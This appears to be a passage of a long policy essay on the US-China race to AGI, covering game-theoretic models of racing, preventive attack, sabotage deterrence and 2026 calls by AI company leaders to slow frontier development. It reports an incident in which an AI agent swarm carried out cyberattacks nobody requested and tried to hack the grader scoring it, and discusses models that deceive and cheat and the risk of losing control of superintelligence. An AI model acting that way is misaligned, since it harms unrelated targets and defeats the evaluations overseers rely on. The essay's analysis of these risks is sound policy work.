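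He did want an eventual deal with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and stop competing.

Amodei's version, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), relied more on persuasion. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. Democracies therefore had to be ahead when powerful AI arrived. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries the means to keep up. The coalition would seek military superiority, which critics say Beijing would read as aggression, but it would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. This would isolate its opponents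 until they were better off accepting the same offer. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

Both plans are weakest just before victory, when they run into the commitment problem and give China a motive for a preventive attack. Mark Brakel, a policy director at the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) that China and Russia would probably attack first to avoid permanent American dominance. Aschenbrenner himself had expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", and hoped that an early offer would prevent one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he made the dangerous world he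 described more likely by presenting superintelligence as a matter of national survival.

Both men had money at stake, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, and it reportedly managed over $1.5 billion by 2026.

### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within days in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He argued that developers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so if either side finished the race, both would lose everything to the AI.

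Tegmark proposed that countries build only "tool AI", which he defined as AI that people can control. Governments already require makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors to show that the chance of failure is below a set limit, and under his proposal companies would have to give a similar guarantee before building AGI. He did not think this required a treaty. He argued that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting its own country's companies build something that could overthrow it, so each would forbid uncontrollable AGI at home. The two could then press other countries to do the same.

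Readers pointed out that defining tool AI as controllable assumes that the hard problem of control has been solved. People can clearly control a program that predicts protein shapes, but the argument is about general assistants and agents, which customers want and which are much harder to show are controllable.

A reader named Akash asked Tegmark what would change his mind, and whether he would support the entente if compelling evidence emerged that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and had worse safety plans than the Americans. Tegmark replied that it was a mistake to think either country would hold back only because of an agreement, and repeated that both would do so out of self-interest once they understood the danger. He named no evidence that would change his mind. His position is consistent if AGI is certain to escape control, since a second country would gain nothing by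 joining a suicidal race, but it leaves open what to do if one government thinks the danger is small.

Another reader noted that racing could then make sense even with a high risk of losing control. To see how, suppose that an American official values an American victory at 1, loss of control at 0 and Chinese dominance at v, somewhere in between. China will build AGI whatever the United States does. If the United States stays out, China has a 30% chance of losing control, so staying out is worth 0.7v. If the United States races, haste raises the chance that someone loses control to 50%, and the United States wins 80% of the remaining cases. Racing is then worth

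0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.4 + 0.1v,

which is better than staying out if v is below two-thirds. If racing brings a 90% chance of losing control, v has to be below about 0.12, so the official would have to think Chinese dominance nearly as bad as human beings losing control for good. These probabilities are invented, but they show why people who agree that AGI is very dangerous can still disagree about racing. The calculation also takes it for granted that China will build AGI regardless.

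### Was China racing to AGI?

In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to build AGI was between American companies and that China was not taking part. They reported that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, that the leadership had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

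Official documents mostly support them. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to take the development of general AI seriously and guard against its risks. The Chinese term it used can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the instruction is weaker evidence of a race than an English translation suggests.

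Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. That comparison looks selective given Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion, although American companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, which he thinks will need to interact with the physical world. Brakel nevertheless lists him among the leading voices against restraint.

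Export controls make the evidence from spending hard to interpret, because a country that wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would also concentrate on efficient models and practical uses. A better test is whether the government had gathered the country's scarce chips into one large project, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind that article, so it is not independent of the one in The Wire China. Most likely, by 2025 several Chinese companies were trying to build AGI while their government had other priorities. That undercuts Helberg's claim, but companies can cause accidents without any government's encouragement, and Beijing could change its priorities faster than foreigners would notice.

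### Cooperation in the same years

The two governments kept talking while the controls tightened. In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not limit anyone's work. The summit's most lasting product was an international scientific report on the risks of AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for which China nominated an expert. A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, also agreed on testing new models before release. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China.

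Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to open official talks on AI. Their officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. The American side raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. The two sides heard each other's views on the risks but issued no joint statement.

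In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had said this jointly with the United States. The statement is a political promise with no means of verification, and it does not cover AI in the systems that warn of an attack, where an error could mislead the humans who decide. Like the hotline of 1963, it required neither side to give up anything it valued, since neither leader wanted to hand the nuclear decision to a machine.

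Scientists went further than their governments. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell met Chinese colleagues including Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers about their abilities. In Venice that September, they called on countries to develop ways to verify each other's safety claims. No government adopted the red lines, but some of the Chinese participants had influence at home. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise in June 2024 and brought up the risks of AI at a meeting of the party's Central Committee a month later.

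Brakel had hoped that two meetings would keep China involved: a gathering of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and a summit in Paris in February 2025. The institutes formed an international network without China. In Paris, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to, and US Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by worrying about safety. Chinese researchers launched their own counterpart to the safety institutes at the summit, with government support.

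In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for governing AI worldwide at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the United States published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai that week. Transformer reports that at one meeting a Chinese participant said the American plan's opening line about global dominance had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

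## Does racing serve the racer? Arguments and models of 2025 and 2026

The American plan of July 2025 assumed that winning the race would make the United States safer. A group of papers written between late 2024 and October 2026 examines whether it would. Most of them consider only a government's self-interest, not the good of humanity, because advocates of racing argue on that basis.

### When a lead invites an attack

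A country that pulls ahead gives its rival a reason to attack before the lead becomes decisive. The bargaining theory of war, which Fearon and Powell developed, shows how large the lead has to be to give the rival that reason.

Suppose that everything the United States and China dispute is worth 1 in total. The United States would win a war today with probability p₁, and would win one with the higher probability p₂ after building AGI. War costs the United States a and China b, as shares of what is at stake. If China fights today, it can expect 1 − p₁ − b. If it waits, the United States will later be able to get p₂ − a by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves China with at most 1 − p₂ + a. Attacking now is therefore better for China if

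1 − p₁ − b > 1 − p₂ + a,

which simplifies to

p₂ − p₁ > a + b.

War becomes possible when the expected shift in power exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. This simple version assumes that a war would settle the dispute for good and that the United States cannot pay China enough in advance to make waiting worthwhile.

If AGI would raise the American chance of winning a war with China from 50% to 90%, and each country would lose 15% of what is at stake by fighting, China gains by attacking before the United States has AGI, because the shift in the odds (0.4) is larger than the combined losses (0.3). Fighting now is worth 0.35 to China, and waiting is worth at most 0.25. Both countries would do better than this war if the United States promised China a permanent share of 0.4 and kept 0.6. But once it had AGI, the United States could get 0.75 by going to war, and China would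 have no way to hold it to the promise.

Nuclear weapons make such an attack much less attractive. If a war would do each side damage worth half of what is at stake, the combined damage equals everything at stake, and no shift in power can exceed that. A leader might hope to limit the damage by using a cyberattack or a few missiles aimed at data centres. If the damage to each side were worth 5% of the stakes, a shift of just over ten percentage points would be enough to make attacking worthwhile, provided that the attack worked and the other side did not escalate.

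Doubt about AGI also makes war less likely. A Chinese leader who sees only a one-in-four chance that the American project will bring the 40-point shift expects a shift of 10 points, which is too small to justify losing 30 points in a war.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push leaders to strike, either to keep AGI from a rival or to secure its advantages for themselves. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, and concluded that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He saw a trap in this for anyone who advises governments. Most people would say that officials should hear how much AI could change the world, but officials who believe it have more reason to attack. Advocates of cooperation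 face the same difficulty, since they need leaders to be frightened enough to negotiate.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the RAND study and doubt that China or the United States would start a war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless computing project. They add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They would worry more if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at an explosive rate, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

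History supports their doubts. The attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 all hit countries without nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. However, some people expect superintelligence to make a superpower's own arsenal useless, which none of these programmes threatened to do.

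### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates of racing their two main beliefs, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived as a sudden leap and could defeat nuclear deterrents. They argue that anyone who believes all this should also expect a race to bring war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home.

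Their argument about war rules out the ways the United States might race safely. If its rivals did not realise what superintelligence could do, they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. It would struggle to hide its progress, because data centres use a great deal of power and employ many people, and spies got into even the original Manhattan Project. China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but then the two countries would have to be nearly level, and the Americans would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted them to use for safety work. Better security could preserve the lead by stopping Chinese spies from stealing American models, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

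This leaves out the possibility that a rival accepts its decline. A state that puts survival first must fear nuclear retaliation at least as much as becoming weaker. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a state might gamble on a limited strike, and they point to a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a war game risk nothing by attacking, so the game is weak evidence about what a government would do.

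They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, and argue only that the risk is greater if the belief in a decisive advantage is correct. A system that could overpower every army would be as dangerous as anything could be if nobody controlled it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because such a system would probably come from very fast progress, perhaps with AI systems improving their successors, and control methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next. The claim about severity is true almost by definition, but the claim about likelihood is less certain, because AI that speeds up capabilities research could also speed up safety research.

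Even a large risk of losing control might not stop a self-interested government, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It will build, because 10% is less than 20%. Restraint serves its interests only if an agreement can reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

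The threat to democracy would come from the winner's own project. Superintelligence would give its controllers the same advantage over other Americans that it gave the United States over other countries. A company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment could use that control to carry out a coup. A race makes this more likely because the project has to be quick and secret. This is a good reason for voters and legislators to oppose a race. It is a weaker argument that racing is self-defeating, since officials who expect to control the project may not mind having more power.

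Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They value joint restraint at 10 for each country and a joint race at 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the country it beats gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above about 11%, so they think even very imperfect verification could be enough. But they also write that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, the required chance rises to 72%. The 11% figure applies only to a government that thinks a joint race would be almost as bad as a defeat.

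Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that none of this applies to a country that wants a general lead in technology and does not expect superintelligence to overturn the balance of power. They are arguing against Aschenbrenner's kind of race, so their argument largely does not cover David Sacks's hope that the world will run on American chips and software.

### Four tables and a hidden assumption

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, and change its values in three steps. The last column of this table, calculated from their numbers, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for holding back to be as good as racing.

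| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Cooperation has extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

They lower the value of a joint race because AGI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways. They define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something equally bad. An AI with the wrong goals might take over. People might use an obedient AI to seize power, or a rival might start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks might bring down societies that could have survived each one separately, or people might hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. Technical work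 on making AI follow its makers' intentions directly addresses only the first danger. Addressing the rest also requires laws, institutions and agreements, which take time.

Advocates of racing reply that speed helps safety research, because researchers learn most from the newest models and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this argument some merit, but respond that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. They also point out that much safety research consists of tests for danger, and that the results are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

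They lower the value of racing alone because a small lead may not bring dominance. A country at capability level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country that is behind can also catch up by stealing models. The authors put AI companies at two or three on a common five-point security scale, where only the top level would keep out a determined great power.

After these two changes, the table still does not support restraint. At the third stage, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are correct that racing is no longer strictly better in every case, but it is never worse. The table becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5. They justify this increase by arguing that deterrence and cooperation reduce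 the risks and that cooperation may also make war less likely. This assumes that cooperation will work fairly well, which advocates of racing deny.

However, their conclusion has better support than it appears from the tables. They lower the value of a joint race because of the danger, but not the value of racing alone. If one reckless country is enough to endanger everyone, both outcomes in which only one country races should also lose a point. Racing alone, already lowered for doubts about dominance, is then worth 2, and holding back alone is worth −1. With joint restraint still at 3, this is a stag hunt, and the required trust is about 67%.

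The paper's values are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the amount of trust the countries need depends on the size of those values. Changing the value of defeat in the final table from 0 to −5 raises the trust needed from 33% to 75%.

They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this never happens, because each country's choice affects the other's. A government that starts racing convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless. This is their main disagreement with Aschenbrenner, who expected China to make an all-out effort once it understood what was at stake. The evidence from 2025, when China's government had other priorities, fits their view better, but it cannot show what China will do if its leaders start to expect superintelligence soon.

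### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to prevent a race without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and keep missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. The paper also calls on states to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to stay competitive.

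The idea is to keep the peace by using the motive for preventive attack. Sabotage harms both sides much less than war does, so by the inequality above, a smaller shift in power is enough to make it worthwhile. If every government knows this, none should waste money on a project that others will destroy.

The threat of sabotage can deter governments only if they agree on what would provoke it. In the Cuban missile crisis, each side could see the American ships and the Soviet missiles. But an AI model improves in many small steps, and nobody knows which one would bring dominance. A government might bomb a building because it wrongly believed its rival was training a far more powerful model there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that both sides must already believe that others will sabotage a dangerous project, and that someone may always fail to realize this.

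Sabotage may also fail. Even states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, including in wartime. A government that expected sabotage would guard its data centres and use AI to find weaknesses in its own software. If only missiles could stop a project, a rival would have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear war. Better algorithms and ways to train one model across many sites will eventually leave fewer large targets. The attacks on Iran had not ended its nuclear programme after six months.

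The more a government stands to gain from its project, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose the government gains G if the project succeeds and loses L if rivals wreck it. The threat deters the government only if the chance of sabotage succeeding is greater than G/(G + L). That chance must be above two-thirds if G is twice L, and above 95% if G is twenty times L. Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that G is enormous. The fear that sabotage will lead to war adds to L, which lowers the chance of success needed to deter the government.

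RAND researchers have been among the main critics of MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed it as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, calls MAIM compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) gives up on both winning the race and slowing it. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster whatever path AGI takes.

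Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about MAIM. Sabotage could escalate to nuclear war, but so could a race, and they cannot tell which is riskier. A few years of mutual fear might give researchers and diplomats time to find something better. It might also encourage each government to build AI systems designed to defeat an enemy, and such systems could be harder to control.

### Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer

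Abraham and colleagues also study a longer version of their single-round game, because countries can change course before AGI arrives. In each round, AGI arrives with probability r and the game ends. Otherwise, both countries collect the ordinary profits from AI and play again. Let g be the extra profit per round that a country makes from steady joint development, compared with speeding up alone. If each country chooses one strategy and sticks to it, joint restraint is stable when

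r/(1 − r) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < g.

The part in square brackets is the temptation to race in the single-round game. It equals 1 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, where A = 12, B = 2, x = 0.2 and c = 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, g needs to be only a little over 0.11. At 50% it must exceed 1, and at 80% it must exceed 4.

Each country can also threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. Suppose that a round of joint restraint earns each country 1, speeding up alone earns 1.5 and a joint race earns 0.5. Speeding up alone now earns more in the short run, so without the threat both countries race. With the threat, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round stays below about 64%. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for the punishment to deter cheating. The threat also works only if each country can see what the other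 is doing.

This supports starting early, while there are still profits to lose and time to punish cheats. It also suggests that an agreement would be under the most strain shortly before AGI arrived, when breaking it would be most dangerous. By then, an agreement that relies on the threat of a renewed race would need to give its members some other reason to comply.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries value the prize equally and see the same risks, but they note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China about putting them to use. Suppose that coming second is worth 8 to China instead of 2, because it can profit from AGI that others invent. China would then prefer to hold back if the United States did. But the United States would still race, and China's best reply would be to race too, so one country that badly wants to be first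 is enough to start a race.

In a later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of powerful models. Root found that these dangers could create the conditions for rivals to cooperate on non-proliferation.

### When a state would pause for its own sake

Roussel and colleagues look for the point at which a self-interested state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, and losing control brings a loss of C, which can be greater than 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W = 1. A country that pauses avoids all risk. A country that races goes faster but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. The parameter σ measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the higher it is, the less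 likely a burst of speed is to decide who wins.

Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (here 0.85) and let k = (1 − s)/σ. For two equally capable countries, each will pause if the other does when

C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᵏ) / [2(1 − s)] − 1,

and will pause even if the other races when

C ≥ sW(eᵏ − 1) / [2(1 − s)] − 1.

The table gives these thresholds for the three cases that Roussel and colleagues plot.

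| Equally capable rivals | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefits (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first case, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At ratios between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses without needing to trust the other. For someone who thinks human extinction is a hundred times worse than losing a contest for power, the ratio would be far above every threshold in the table.

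When one country has a large lead, it may pause while the weaker country races. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty. If C is 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win even if it pauses. The weaker country races, since that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, though it would also pause if C were above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call racing against a paused leader "subversion". It counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that a big lead would make the race safe, because the leader's caution gives a more reckless rival a better chance of winning.

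In the model, if both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence with no risk, and the leader is still more likely to build it first. This is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium, and nobody knows how to guarantee perfect safety. A real moratorium would delay superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and might still leave some danger at the end. Including either the delay or the remaining danger in the model would make pausing less attractive.

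The risk of 15% is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Lowering the risk to 5% in the first case raises the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to 2.9. But it lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 5.2, because in this model a country that takes less risk also gains less speed.

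What matters in practice is how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues think belief in the danger is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the government institutes that followed it. But most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, and it leaves out the US government's change of direction in 2025. As that change shows, government policy can evidently move in the opposite direction to public alarm.

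### What if China is not racing?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue without equations. They claim that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, that an American race could provoke it into starting, and that nobody can be confident of controlling the result. If these claims are right, racing exposes the United States to avoidable risks of defeat, war and loss of control, while the United States would give up little by holding back as long as China does the same.

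They add a cause of war that the simpler models leave out. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much an AI system adds to military power. Two countries could therefore both expect to win the same war. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military networks. The authors say AI could also help peace, by monitoring agreements or even by making promises binding, which would reduce the commitment problem.

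In reply to Aschenbrenner, they ask how the United States, even if it avoided a Chinese attack, would either persuade China to accept American safety rules or disarm China without unbearable losses. The United States would also have to want strict safety rules for itself, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

Their argument depends on the claim that China is not already racing, which is based mostly on what its government says and does in public. A secret programme would go unnoticed for a while, though probably not for long, given how many chips it would need. If China were already racing, their warning about provoking it would be much weaker, but the danger of losing control of the AI would remain.

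### What should come first?

Almost all of these writers want some cooperation between rivals, but they disagree about whether it should come before safety research and deterrence. Brian Tomasik's 2013 essay put technical research ahead of diplomacy. The best argument for that order is that a treaty only delays the danger, and countries will face it again when the treaty fails unless someone has learned how to control superintelligence by then. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which no inspector could monitor.

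Countries can also share safety research without an agreement. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give its safety methods away. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because methods that make an AI system follow instructions reliably also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

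Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue the opposite. Even if researchers discover that a model is dangerous, a developer in a race may be unable to stop its release. Many of the dangers they list also have no technical solution. They call cooperation essential to any acceptable plan for building AGI, and consider it safer than deterrence because it is unlikely to lead to war.

Cooperation depends on the other two in turn. Inspectors need ways to check what a data centre is doing, and developing these is a technical problem. Abraham and colleagues think distrust will persist without such methods, even when both countries would gain from restraint. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about the methods and see political will as the larger obstacle. But they rely on a kind of deterrence. They doubt a treaty would need strong penalties, because any country that broke it would have to fear an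 attack.

A strict ranking is hard to defend because extra time and more people working on safety each make the other more valuable. The best use of a donor's or government's next dollar depends on how much others already spend and how open leaders are to persuasion, and none of these papers measures either. Shared safety research is the easiest place to start, because it helps even if every negotiation fails. Threats of sabotage should come last, because a mistake could start a war.

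### Who would control a joint project?

The most ambitious form of cooperation is a single international project to build AGI for everyone, as Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed in 2018. It would end the race, but it could also concentrate power more than any national project. Katzke and Futerman fear that whoever controls an American superintelligence could overthrow American democracy. Their reasoning applies at least as well to a joint project. Its managers, or the governments that appointed them, would control the most powerful technology in the world with no rival left to resist them, so a dictatorship that took over the project might never face a challenge from outside.

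Spreading the facilities across several countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 proposed for nuclear plants, would help less with AI. Seizing one uranium plant gives a country only that plant, whereas copying a trained model's weights gives it the whole model, which it can run if it has enough chips. The partners could divide the chips among themselves or require several governments to approve each important use. Both measures would slow the project, and every partner would still have to trust that no one had made a secret copy.

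The objection is much weaker against agreements that limit what each country builds and leave several developers in place. No single group would control everything, and rivals could still watch each other. But the race could start again, because each country would keep the people and machines it needed to compete.

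## Who was asked to slow down in 2026: companies, investors and lawmakers

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said publicly, within nine hours, that frontier AI should advance more slowly. The companies were racing each other as well as China. None promised to slow down by any particular amount.

### The summer before

In July Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called for an American-led body to test the most advanced models before release and slow the industry if necessary. He based the idea on FINRA, the organisation through which Wall Street's brokers regulate themselves, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

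The same summer, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. People in the industry call this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing AI models).

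Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI development was accelerating dangerously. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts went viral four days before Amodei's essay. With the midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal.

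Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at ten in the morning, Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." At half past twelve Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis, who responded at seven in the evening, was the most guarded. He thought the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

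This kind of agreement is easy to give. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, then launched his own AI company a few months later. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk also had a business relationship with Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, rents a large amount of data-centre capacity from him.

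### What Amodei proposed

Earlier in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

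He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now learn from models that deceive and cheat. He believed that spending an extra year or two on making models follow their developers' intentions could greatly reduce the risk.

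He set out three steps, which countries and companies could take in any order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank regulators sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
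2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments help, because competition law makes some of these agreements risky.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, as far as they can check compliance.

The evaluators matter to every later step because a company that promises to slow down has to show rivals that it has done so, and its own reports cannot show this. Amodei conceded as much about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote, a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

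For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements, from easiest to hardest, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarised. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that each country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, and compared the limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

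Satellites could check the missile caps, but they cannot measure how quickly an AI model is improving its successor. Checking a speed limit would require evaluators like those in the first step to work inside Chinese laboratories, and Chinese evaluators to work inside American ones. This would revive the Cold War fear that inspectors would spy.

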